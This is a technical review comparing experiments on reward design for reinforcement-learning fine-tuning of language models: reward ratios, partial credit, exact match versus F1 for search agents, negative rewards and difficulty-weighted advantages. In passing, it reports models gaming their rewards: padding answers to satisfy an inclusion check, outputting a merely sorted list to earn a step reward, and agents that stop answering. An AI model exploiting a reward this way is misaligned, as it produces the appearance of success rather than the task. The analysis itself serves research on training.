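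GRPO cancels the scale and offset of the total reward, so the effect of the reward values depends on how wide the correctness range is relative to the format range. This ratio is 6 to 1 in the standard setting. The paper's second setting, "Equal max", narrows the correctness range to between −1 and 1. Correctness and format then have the same maximum of 1, but the correctness range is still twice as wide.

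Two more settings changed the values during training. The abrupt schedule used the 2-to-1 values for 30 steps, then widened the correctness reward to its full range and halved the format reward, for a ratio of 12 to 1. The gradual schedule started at 1 to 1 and moved smoothly to 3 to 1. The scores are overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use. The last column shows how often the smallest model correctly made no call when no suitable tool was available.

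| Correctness range : format range | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | No call when no tool fits (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 1 throughout | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| 2 : 1 throughout | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 : 1, then 12 : 1 after step 30 | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.3 | 10.6 |
| 1 : 1 rising gradually to 3 : 1 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 | 57.2 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should outweigh format and that reward values should change gradually. The table supports neither conclusion very well. The gradual schedule gave correctness less relative weight than the standard setting at every step, and for the first two-thirds of training it gave less than the 2-to-1 setting that did worse. Yet it beat the standard setting on two of the three models and nearly matched it on the third. The two schedules also start and end at different ratios, so comparing them can't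 separate the effect of the speed of change from the effect of the values.

There is another reason to doubt that the abrupt switch caused the worse results. If all four responses to a prompt earn the same format reward, that reward drops out of the advantages, and normalization cancels the scale of the remaining reward. The switch at step 30 could therefore affect only groups in which format still varied, and the researchers chose that step because the format reward had usually risen a lot by then. The abrupt schedule and the constant 2-to-1 setting used identical rewards for the first 30 steps and finished within about a point of each other on every model. This suggests that the early steps may have decided the outcome, but that would make the gradual schedule's result hard to explain, since it put even less weight on correctness early on.

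The 1.5-billion-parameter model's large drop also comes mainly from a change in one behavior, making no call when no tool fits. Its score on a basic test of writing calls correctly was about 78% in all four settings. A reward for longer reasoning had a similar effect, lowering the model's overall score to 33.2 and its rate of correctly making no call to 4.5%. Whether a run keeps or loses this behavior could easily depend on the seed, and the paper gives one score per setting with no measure of spread.

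### Partial credit for tool calls, programs and sequences

Qian and colleagues also varied how much reward a partly correct call earns. Their standard reward scores tool names, parameter names and parameter values separately. Three coarser versions merge these checks in stages. The coarsest gives the maximum correctness reward if the set of calls is identical to the reference and the minimum otherwise.

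All three models did best with the finest grading. All-or-nothing grading lowered the overall score from 46.2 to 36.7 for the 1.5B Qwen model, from 53.0 to 51.4 for the 3B one, and from 44.1 to 36.0 for Llama. The Qwen model's decline was again mostly in its ability to avoid unneeded tool calls. Llama kept that ability but got worse at writing calls, and its score on the basic test fell from 74% to 52%. These runs favored partial credit because, with only four rollouts per prompt, an all-or-nothing reward would often have given every response the same correctness score.

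An experiment on competitive programming had a different result. A 24-billion-parameter model was trained in two separate runs of 250 steps, one with a pass/fail reward and the other with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. The training pipeline discarded groups in which all rewards were the same, and the proportional reward cut the discarded data to a third, which made training faster. But the final score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 2% lower than with the pass/fail reward, and the model's answers lengthened more slowly. Normalizing advantages within each group can give a small reward among zeros as much weight as a full reward, but these runs largely avoided that effect because they normalized over a whole minibatch.

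One likely explanation is that the number of tests passed is a poor measure of progress toward a correct program. A program that uses too slow a method can pass every small test and fail only the large ones. It then receives most of the reward, even though a correct solution would need a different method. A tool call with the right name and one wrong parameter is much closer to the correct call. This explanation matches the theoretical result that partial credit helps more when partly correct and fully correct answers share features, but neither experiment measured how similar those answers were.

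In a third comparison, partial credit made little difference. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzles with unique solutions: finding the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time, and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. The model had to give the chosen items in order and their number. One reward gave 1 for the exact sequence and 0 otherwise. The other gave the fraction of the sequence that was correct before the first mistake, minus 0.1 if the length was wrong. Each run had 120 updates with eight rollouts per prompt.

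The scores below are the share of test problems on which the most common of 256 sampled answers was correct.

| Reward | Activities: sequence | Activities: count | Subsequence: sequence | Subsequence: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count only | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Exact sequence only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit for a correct beginning | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

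What the reward checked mattered far more for finding the right sequence than whether it gave partial credit. Both sequence rewards beat the count-only reward by more than 30 points. They also led by 5 to 12 points on the count, which they did not reward. The only sizable gap between the two sequence rewards was 7 points on the subsequence count, in favor of partial credit. It is a little surprising that partial credit made so little difference, given how rarely the untrained model succeeded. On the activity test, even 256 samples contained a correct sequence for only 14% of problems. However, the training problems had different lengths from the test problems, and half of all the problems came with hints, so success may have been more common in training.

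On the subsequence task, a small format reward changed the model's behavior without improving its reasoning. When only the count earned a reward, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates. When the reward was 0.9 for the count and 0.1 for a format that required a reasoning section, responses stayed long, but the model still rarely found the right sequence. The second version also allowed longer responses, so the reward was not the only difference between the two.

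### Exact match against word overlap in search agents

The most direct disagreement concerns agents that answer questions by searching a text collection. Their answers are usually a few words long, and two scoring methods are common. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is the same as a reference answer after minor clean-up, and 0 otherwise. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" contains no wrong words but only half of the reference's words, so its F1 is 0.67.

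Jayadas and colleagues compared exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 as rewards. The floor applies only to properly formatted answers that share no words with the reference, so a very long answer with an F1 of 0.05 earns less than a properly formatted one with no overlap. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B using GRPO, with five rollouts per question, on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts. They then measured exact match on seven question sets, six of which were not used in training. The untrained model averaged 0.092.

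| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with a 0.1 floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

These are the best scores within the first 180 steps, the longest period that all nine runs share. The exact-match reward came last at every seed. It also came last on average when the researchers scored the same answers by F1 or by whether they contained the reference. The two F1 rewards were too close to rank.

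The result is less certain with longer training. At seed 44, the exact-match run reached 0.318 by step 310, ahead of the floor version's 0.309, so a model trained on a reward that gives fewer signals may just need more time. Each figure also comes from the best of many checkpoints, chosen using the same questions used to calculate the score. The researchers think only the 6.9-point gap at seed 44 is clearly larger than the error this selection could introduce.

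Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact matches are too rare to give GRPO much to compare. At the start, about 4.6% of training rollouts matched exactly. If every question had that success rate, 79% of groups of five would contain no match and contribute nothing. At the peak rate of 20% to 22%, about 30% still would. They did not record how often groups had identical rewards, but gradients were smallest under exact match at every seed, as expected if this explanation is right.

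The trained agents' behavior suggests that exact match gave them less reason to finish. On questions that need several facts, the exact-match agents failed to finish 22.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% under F1 and 5.0% with the floor. An exact-match agent that finishes with a wrong answer earns 0, the same as one that keeps searching until it runs out of space, whereas many wrong answers earn something under F1. Among finished attempts with two searches, the number that worked best for all three groups, the exact-match agents were the most accurate, at 0.386 against 0.378 and 0.341. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since each reward led the agents to finish a different set of questions.

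### Plain F1 and the answer-avoidance collapse

*R1-Searcher* (2025) also found F1 better than exact match, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its exact-match reward was +1 or −1, while F1 runs from 0 to 1, so the two rewards differed in scale and offset as well as partial credit. A third reward, which only required the correct answer to appear somewhere in the response, led to long answers padded with irrelevant material. *ZeroSearch* (2025) adopted F1 after preliminary runs in which the model wrote overlong answers that were more likely to include the right one. The paper attributes this to exact match, but the description fits a check for inclusion much better, since a strict exact match would give such answers no reward.

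Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using PPO, and the exact match reward beat the plain F1 reward at both sizes. Model size can't explain the disagreement, because the 7B result conflicts with *R1-Searcher*. The 3B models were nearly tied when evaluated on F1, with averages of 0.352 and 0.350.

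Xu and colleagues traced the poor results to a collapse in which the agent stopped answering. The overall score and the share of questions answered both fell sharply, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly stable. They argue that the agent avoids the effort of answering because a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn a reward of 0.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a missing answer and a wrong answer also both earn 0 under exact match. Under either scheme, answering has some chance of earning a positive reward, so refusing never has a higher expected reward. The incentive to answer is if anything stronger under F1, which also gives credit for partly correct answers. In the same paper, an exact-match run with a prompt that demanded explicit reasoning also ended with an agent that refused to answer, so the problem isn't confined to F1. The collapse looks more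 like an optimization failure than a rational response to the reward. PPO's learned baseline may have contributed, but the researchers did not run the F1 comparison with another algorithm.

Whatever the cause, a small penalty prevented the collapse. The revised reward subtracts 0.1 if the agent gives no answer and another 0.1 if it never searches. The next table compares these results with those of Jayadas and colleagues. Both groups used the same seven question sets, and the scores are average exact match.

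| Model | Algorithm | Exact match | Plain F1 | F1 plus an incentive to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, Jayadas and colleagues, mean of three seeds | GRPO | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| 3B, Xu and colleagues | PPO | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| 7B, Xu and colleagues | PPO | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |

The rewards in the last column are similar. For an agent that has searched, the penalty scheme gives −0.1 for no answer, 0 for a completely wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. The floor scheme gives 0, 0.1 and 1. If both are rescaled so that no answer is worth 0 and a correct answer is worth 1, a completely wrong answer is worth 0.09 under the penalty scheme and 0.1 under the floor scheme. Two groups with different models and algorithms arrived at almost the same reward for different reasons, and in both cases it beat exact match. Their findings differ on plain F1, which works only if the agent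 keeps answering. Jayadas and colleagues did not see the agent stop answering without the floor, and they regard the conditions that trigger this collapse as an open question.

Neither group tested an exact-match reward with the same small incentive to answer. That run would show how much of the gain comes from partial credit for overlapping words and how much from teaching the agent to finish. Since the exact-match agents in the 0.8B experiment did worse mainly because they didn't finish, the incentive alone might produce much of the gain.

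### Rewarding correct answers or penalizing wrong ones

In the mathematics experiments described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only on its wrong answers did better than one trained only on its correct answers when both had many attempts at each problem. They also trained a model on both kinds of answers, with less weight on the correct ones, which improved overall pass@k results across three sets of mathematics problems.

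Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, report what looks like the reverse. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on a single mathematics problem, with one rollout per update. With rewards of 1 and 0, both models learned to solve the problem every time, usually within a few hundred updates, and improved on other problems too. With rewards of 0 and −1, the average reward stayed near −1, so nearly every answer was wrong, and accuracy on other problems kept falling in almost all runs. The researchers plotted five runs per setting, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

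The update had no baseline, so the raw reward multiplied the gradient. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the proof that adding a constant to every reward has no effect in GRPO. Hu and colleagues separately tested GRPO's advantage formula with rewards of 1 and 0. Rewards of 0 and −1 would have produced the same advantages.

Even without a baseline, as noted earlier, the two reward schemes have the same average update. The difference lies in the individual updates.

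Suppose a model can give four answers. A and B are correct and each have a probability of 10%, while C and D are wrong and each have a probability of 40%. As in the earlier analysis of stalling, each answer has its own score. The table shows how the scores change after one update with a step size of 1.

| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 and 0, model samples A | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
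| Rewards of 0 and −1, model samples C | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Average over all samples, either scheme | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Rewarding A raises its probability and lowers that of every other answer, including B, the other correct one. Penalizing C raises the probability of every other answer, including D, the other wrong one, which gains four times as much as either A or B. With many samples per update, C and D are both penalized and the errors cancel. With one sample, each update mostly moves probability from one wrong answer to the other.

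This plausibly explains both results. Training on wrong answers leaves the model able to produce correct answers it hasn't sampled, which helps when it gets many attempts, while training on correct answers concentrates probability on the solutions it sampled. But a penalty doesn't indicate what the model should do instead. A language model can produce an enormous number of wrong answers, and if each update uses a single rollout, a long series of penalties can push it toward worse and worse text. Hu and colleagues tested four rollouts per update only with rewards of 1 and 0, so whether larger batches would have prevented this with rewards of 0 and −1 is unknown.

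Negative updates helped in another of their experiments, where the model initially solved the training problem less than 5% of the time. Rewards of 1 and 0 without a baseline taught the model to solve that problem, but its accuracy on other problems fell below its starting level. GRPO's advantage formula, which makes wrong answers less likely when the group contains a correct one, prevented that fall in two of the Llama runs and three of the Qwen runs, but accuracy still collapsed in the others. These runs differed from ordinary GRPO because only the first of four rollouts contributed to each update.

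### Partial credit first, binary reward later

A schedule that starts with partial credit and later switches to a binary reward could in principle combine the advantages of both. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a binary reward gives a signal in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. If training on partial credit raises the success rate to 5%, about a third of groups will contain a success. Switching to the binary reward at that point would remove the risk that the model gets stuck producing mediocre answers, as in the stalling theorem.

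*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* cites one success with this approach, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their starting model almost never produced a fully correct answer. Training it first with partial rewards and then with a binary reward gave better performance than using the binary reward from the start. This shows that the early partial credit helped, but showing that the switch also helped would require a comparison with partial credit throughout.

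Alam and Rastogi tried a staged schedule that failed. The usual first step in solving the activity puzzle is to sort the activities by finishing time, so they rewarded correct sorting first and the correct count afterwards. After 10 updates on sorting, the model could still learn from the second reward. After 20 or 30 updates it had great difficulty, and after 30 its count accuracy did not improve even on the training problems.

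A run that used the sorting reward throughout shows why. The model gave the sorted list as its final answer, without removing overlapping activities, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Sorting was meant to be a step toward the solution, but sorting alone was enough to earn the reward. In the run that switched rewards, the model was probably producing so few correct counts by the time of the switch that the second phase had little to reinforce. An equal mix of the sorting, sequence and count rewards avoided the collapse but did no better than the sequence reward alone.

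A poorly chosen length for the first phase can therefore ruin a run. Alam and Rastogi fixed the length in advance here, as Qian and colleagues did with their 30 steps, so the switch did not depend on what the model had learned. A safer rule would be to switch as soon as full successes are frequent enough for the model to learn from the binary reward. Bottman and Oblomkov's proposal for cutting generous rewards uses the success rate in a similar way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* suggests future work on schemes that adapt to the input and the stage of training.

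### Where the findings agree and clash

The results below compare partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. Each number is the difference in points on that experiment's own test, and a positive number means partial credit scored higher.

| Task and model | Form of partial credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 0.8B, Jayadas and colleagues | Word overlap | +3.4 |
| Tool calls, 1.5B, Qian and colleagues | Matching parts of the call | +9.5 |
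| Tool calls, 3B Qwen, Qian and colleagues | Matching parts of the call | +1.6 |
| Tool calls, 3B Llama, Qian and colleagues | Matching parts of the call | +8.2 |
| Search, 3B, Xu and colleagues | Word overlap | −0.9 |
| Search, 7B, Xu and colleagues | Word overlap | −3.1 |
| Activities, sequence, 7B, Alam and Rastogi | Correct beginning | −1 |
| Subsequence, sequence, 7B, Alam and Rastogi | Correct beginning | −2 |
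| Competitive programming, 24B | Share of tests passed | −2 |

The tasks, algorithms and kinds of partial credit vary along with model size, so these experiments don't establish that partial credit helps small models and slightly harms large ones. Larger models should need partial credit less because they succeed more often on a given task, but *R1-Searcher* found a benefit at 7 billion parameters. In one paper, Qian and colleagues trained two 3B models whose gains differed by more than 6 points. Starting success rate is a more likely explanation than size, but these papers seldom report it for the training problems.

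Most of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the experiment by Jayadas and colleagues, runs with the same reward but different seeds differed by 3 to 5 points. Only the two largest gaps in the table clearly exceed that, and both come from comparisons without repeated runs.

The experiments agree best that a reward of about 0.1 for producing a proper answer, or an equal penalty for failing to, can change a model's behavior far more than such a small value suggests. It kept agents answering in one experiment, accompanied a higher rate of finished answers in another, and kept a model writing out its reasoning in a third. It improved accuracy when the missing behavior was holding the model back, as with the search agents that had stopped answering, but did little for the subsequence puzzle, where the model's main difficulty was finding the sequence.

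Differences in the baseline and the number of samples largely explain the conflicting results on negative rewards. Nobody has isolated why plain F1 collapsed in one setup but worked in two others. All of these experiments compare whole reward designs. None keeps the definition of a partly correct answer fixed while trying several values for it, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so they can suggest when partial credit helps but not how much to give.

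## Experiments with rewards weighted by measured difficulty

The same reward value affects training differently on prompts the model often solves and prompts it rarely solves. Several research groups have therefore made the weight of an answer depend on the success rate itself. After sampling a group of rollouts, the training program computes the share $\hat p$ that are correct and multiplies every advantage in the group by a factor:

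$$A_i^* = f(\hat p)\,A_i$$

The factor multiplies the advantage because normalized GRPO would cancel a factor applied to the reward. GRPO with binary rewards already gives each prompt a total weight of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, so the new total is $f(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, which can differ substantially from the weighting a rule's name suggests.

### Tilting toward hard prompts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning*, object that a flat reward treats adding 2 and 3 like an Olympiad geometry problem. Their default factor is a smooth step:

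$$f(\hat p) = 0.4 + \frac{1.1}{1 + e^{10(\hat p - 0.75)}}$$

A prompt solved once in eight attempts gets a factor of 1.50, one solved four times gets 1.42, and one solved seven times gets 0.64. The factor replaces the division by the standard deviation, so the total weight is $f(\hat p)\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$. The prompt solved once has 46% of the weight of the prompt solved four times, down from 66% under plain GRPO, so the rule gives hard prompts less weight relative to middling ones. Its main effect is to reduce the relative weight of easy prompts, as the prompt solved seven times drops from 66% to 20% of the weight of the prompt solved four times.

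They tested the rule on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text as input, using about 2,700 mathematics problems. The average score over five benchmarks was 59.4 with plain GRPO, 59.4 when they added the factor and kept the division, and 60.0 when the factor replaced the division. With a linear factor and no division, it was 59.0. No run dropped the division without adding a factor, so the gain of 0.6 could come from either change. The researchers had also already removed prompts that the starting model almost always or almost never solved, which left less variation in difficulty for the factor to adjust for.

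*Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) first gives prompts equal weight and then gives harder prompts more. It divides the advantages by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. For binary rewards with observed success rate $\hat p$, this is $2\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so every mixed group (one with both correct and wrong answers) gets the same total weight. It is also twice the variance, so this step is equivalent to the variance-normalized version of GRPO that increases the log-odds of success. The second step multiplies each group's advantages by a factor proportional to $e^{-\hat p/T}$, scaled to average 1 over the mixed groups in the batch. With $T = 2$ and eight rollouts per prompt, a group with one correct answer gets 1.45 times the weight of a group with seven.

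They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.61 |
| With loss averaged over mixed groups only | 37.71 |
| Also divided by mean absolute deviation | 38.65 |
| Also tilted, T = 10 | 39.27 |
| Also tilted, T = 2 | 39.79 |

At T = 10, the hardest and easiest mixed groups of eight differ in weight by only 8%, which should hardly change a run, yet the score rose by 0.6 points. Chance probably explains much of that rise, so the 1.1-point gain at T = 2 is not clearly a result of the difficulty weighting either. The evidence for the whole method is stronger, since it beat GRPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points on three other models and also improved three other algorithms.

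In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted shorter answers as well as correct ones. They divided each reward's distance from the group mean by the number of correct rollouts. With binary rewards, the total weight becomes $(1-\hat p)/G$, which is seven times as large when one rollout in eight is correct as when seven are. In a large group, this rule follows the gradient of $\log p$, which increases as much when $p$ rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%.

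Their actual rewards have three levels. A correct answer gets 1 if it is no more than 10% longer than the shortest correct answer seen so far for that prompt, and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong answer gets 0. They compared the new denominator with the standard deviation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, keeping the rewards the same.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, standard deviation | Accuracy, correct count | Tokens, standard deviation | Tokens, correct count |
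|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 5,334 | 2,921 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 8,696 | 5,350 |
| MATH-500 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 1,870 | 1,417 |
| Minerva | 22.9 | 29.0 | 3,226 | 1,761 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.5 | 43.0 | 5,327 | 3,057 |

Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points and answers became about 40% shorter. But the rule that favors hard prompts lowered the score on AIME, one of the benchmarks where the models score lowest, by 6.6 points.

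It is also doubtful that the answers became shorter because the rule turns easy prompts toward brevity, as Bian and colleagues argue. In an easy group with four short and four long correct answers, the advantages of the short and long answers differ by 2 when dividing by the standard deviation but by 0.06 when dividing by the correct count. In a hard group with one short success, the gap between correct and wrong answers is 3.0 with the standard deviation and 1 with the correct count. The new denominator therefore makes the push for brevity on easy prompts about ten times weaker relative to the push for correctness on hard ones, so something else must have shortened the answers.

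All three of these functions are somebody's guess at a useful shape. The multiplier of Matrenok and colleagues described earlier, $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, instead follows from the aim of solving a prompt at least once in $k$ attempts. They obtain $p^*$, the optimal model's pass rate, from the starting model's pass rate $p_0$ by solving

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta \log\frac{p^*(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p^*)}$$

With $k = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, starting pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90% give multipliers of about 0.89, 0.23 and 0.004, which favor hard prompts far more steeply than the other rules do. The multipliers come from a single measurement before training, so they don't follow the model's progress. This fits the theory, which depends on where the model should end up. Dividing $\beta$ by the multiplier for each prompt gives the same optimum, so the idea also works in methods that have no explicit reward. In tests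 on mathematics and code, the researchers matched a method that directly optimizes success over $k$ attempts, with only a fraction of its rollouts.

### Medium prompts

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, give least weight to both extremes. In their view, more training on solved prompts mostly makes the model more confident, while very hard prompts seldom produce a correct answer to learn from. Their method, CoDaPO, uses the factor

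$$f = c \cdot 4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence, a kind of average probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote. GRPO already favors middling prompts, and this factor strengthens the preference. A prompt solved once in eight attempts gets 29% of the weight of one solved four times, before the effect of confidence.

They also ran the most direct comparison of the competing ideas, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH with four difficulty factors, each combined with four confidence functions. The scores below are averages over the four confidence functions.

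| Difficulty factor | Prompts favored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\hat p$ | Hard | 30.3 |
| $\hat p$ | Easy | 31.3 |
| $(1-2\hat p)^2$ | Both extremes | 29.9 |
| $4\hat p(1-\hat p)$ | Medium | 31.5 |

Plain GRPO scored 30.4. The medium factor came first and the extremes last, but the medium factor beat the easy one by only 0.2. The paper reports 31.98 for the chosen combination in this comparison and 31.53 in another, so a difference of 0.2 means little. Without the confidence term, the medium factor scored 31.3.

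Before updating the model, the full method's second component picks the four prompts with the highest weights from the batch of 16 and samples four new groups for each. It then trains on the whole batch first and on the new groups afterwards. This raised the score from 31.5 to 32.8, a larger gain than the weighting had added. Over seven benchmarks, CoDaPO scored 41.3 against 39.1 for GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 46.7 against 44.6 on the 7-billion-parameter model. The full method also drops the KL penalty and averages the loss over tokens differently, so these scores don't measure the effect of the weighting alone.

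### Weights that the optimizer learns

Each of these rules replaces a single hand-set number with a function that is also set by hand. The smooth step of Chen and colleagues has four constants, while the original reward scheme had two values. Dai and colleagues had to choose a temperature, and they compared its settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the result. Matrenok and colleagues derive their function, but the user must still choose $k$ and β.

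Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DARO*, let the optimizer set the weights. They treat each pass rate from 1/8 to 7/8 as a separate task with its own loss $L_\mu$ and trainable weight $w_\mu$, and minimize

$$\sum_\mu \left(w_\mu L_\mu - \ln w_\mu\right)$$

For a positive loss, the best weight is $1/L_\mu$, which makes every weighted loss equal to 1. The logarithm stops the weights from shrinking to zero. Equal weighted losses are still a target that people choose, since nothing in the data shows that they are desirable.

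Prompts with equal losses can also influence the model by different amounts. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so at the start of an update the loss would be zero if all answers had the same length. It differs from zero mainly because each token counts equally and wrong answers tend to be longer. Zhou, Ma and colleagues derive an approximation along these lines. A prompt whose correct and wrong answers are equally long can have a loss near zero and still produce a large gradient, and the rule would push its weight very high.

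The runs may have been too short for the weights to reach their target values. The optimizer, AdamW, changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update. The learning rate for these weights was 0.001, and the runs had about 600 updates. By the paper's approximation, no loss exceeds 0.5, so every target weight is at least 2. If the weights started at 1, they would all have risen to about 1.6 and stayed close to one another.

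The method did score higher than its competitors on all three models tested. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO | DARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 21.4 |

DAPO is a closer comparison for DARO than GRPO is, because DAPO and DARO both generate answers to 384 prompts per step and discard groups that are all correct or all wrong, while GRPO trains on every group it generates. DARO's gains over DAPO are 2.4, 0.5 and 1.1 points. The gain on the 7-billion-parameter model slightly overstates DARO's advantage, since DAPO did worse than GRPO there.

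### From easier to harder prompts

The best weighting might change as the model learns. To test this, *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided GRPO's advantages by $2\sqrt{\hat p}$ in one run and by $2\sqrt{1-\hat p}$ in another. The total weight becomes $\sqrt{1-\hat p}/2$ in the first run, which favors hard prompts, and $\sqrt{\hat p}/2$ in the second, which favors easy ones.

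With Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH, the hard-focused run did best on AIME 2025, while the easy-focused run did slightly better on single attempts at the easier AMC and MATH problems. The easy-focused run improved fastest early in training, but the hard-focused run did better later.

Their method, A-GRAE, therefore mixes the two versions and shifts the balance with $\omega$, the average reward over the current batch:

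$$f(\hat p) = \frac{\omega}{2\sqrt{\hat p}} + \frac{1-\omega}{2\sqrt{1-\hat p}}$$

When the model answers 20% of the batch correctly, a prompt it solves in seven of eight attempts has 1.7 times the weight of one it solves in one of eight. At 80%, the harder prompt has 1.7 times the weight of the easier one. The weighting shifts toward harder prompts as the model's accuracy rises, rather than switching at a fixed step.

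In the main experiment, however, the rule may have spent little time favoring easy prompts. The starting model already solved 63% of MATH test problems. If its success rate on the training problems was similar, $\omega$ was above one half from the start, and the rule favored hard prompts throughout, more strongly as training went on.

A-GRAE achieved higher single-attempt accuracy than GRPO, with 78.3 versus 76.5 on MATH and 11.3 versus 10.3 on AIME 2025. These results are partly due to a second change, which temporarily reduces the advantages of all correct answers while $\omega$ is low. According to Yu and colleagues, the difficulty weighting mainly improved accuracy on a single attempt, while the reduction mainly helped when the model had many attempts.

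### Why opposite rules all report gains

The next table compares the rules by the total weight each gives a prompt solved once or seven times in eight attempts, relative to one solved four times. The last column gives the change in average accuracy, in points, against the nearest comparison run. The benchmarks differ between papers.

| Rule | Solved 1 of 8 | Solved 7 of 8 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
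| Plain GRPO | 0.66 | 0.66 | – |
| Smooth step in place of the division | 0.46 | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.9 |
| Mean absolute deviation with tilt, T = 2 | 1.21 | 0.83 | +2.1 |
| Division by correct count | 1.75 | 0.25 | +1.2 |
| Medium factor without confidence | 0.29 | 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Factor of $1-\hat p$ | 1.16 | 0.17 | −0.1 |
| Factor of $\hat p$ | 0.17 | 1.16 | +0.8 |

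Differences in model and training data don't explain the disagreement, since Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, as did Zhou, Lu and colleagues. One group shifted weight toward hard prompts and the other shifted it away from them, yet both full methods beat GRPO by about 2 points.

Differences in the baseline matter more. On AIME 2025, the hard-focused method of Dai and colleagues raised the score from a baseline of 8.4 to 10.2. Zhou, Lu and colleagues used the same model and training set, and their plain GRPO scored 11.1. Training and evaluation details therefore changed the score more than the weighting rule did, so a method that beats one group's GRPO baseline might not beat another's.

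Comparing the total weights resolves part of the conflict. The factor $1-\hat p$, which did worse than GRPO, gives hard prompts nearly the same weight relative to middling ones as the successful tilt does (1.16 and 1.21). But easy prompts keep only 17% of a middling prompt's weight under $1-\hat p$, compared with 83% under the tilt. Favoring hard prompts may be harmless or helpful as long as easy ones keep substantial weight. Consistent with this, Zhou, Lu and colleagues found that GRPO averaged 38.0 when trained only on MATH's hardest level, compared with 39.1 on the full set. The correct-count rule appears to be an exception because it also gives easy prompts little weight, but its rewards also depend on length.

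Several of the papers also tested Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A prompt solved in one of eight attempts then has 44% of the weight of one solved in four, so Dr. GRPO favors middling prompts more than GRPO does. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average was 0.8 points below GRPO's in *DARO*, 0.2 below in *Harder Is Better* and 0.1 above in the CoDaPO experiments. Dr. GRPO also changes how answer length counts, but there is no sign in these results that a moderate shift toward middling prompts matters much.

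Some of the remaining disagreement between papers may come from how they measure success. Yu and colleagues found that the weighting that did best on an easy benchmark differed from the one that did best on a hard benchmark, within the same runs. Averaging mostly easy benchmarks could therefore favor a different rule from reporting mainly AIME, even if the trained models were identical.

### What eight rollouts can measure

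All the rules that update during training rely on a very rough measurement. If a prompt's true pass rate is 10%, the standard error of the rate measured from eight independent rollouts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{8}} \approx 0.106$$

If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, the solve rate measured from a group of 8 rollouts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, roughly as large as the rate itself. The measured rate is 0% in 43% of groups, 12.5% in 38%, 25% in 15%, and higher in the rest. Reducing the standard error to 2 percentage points would take 225 rollouts.

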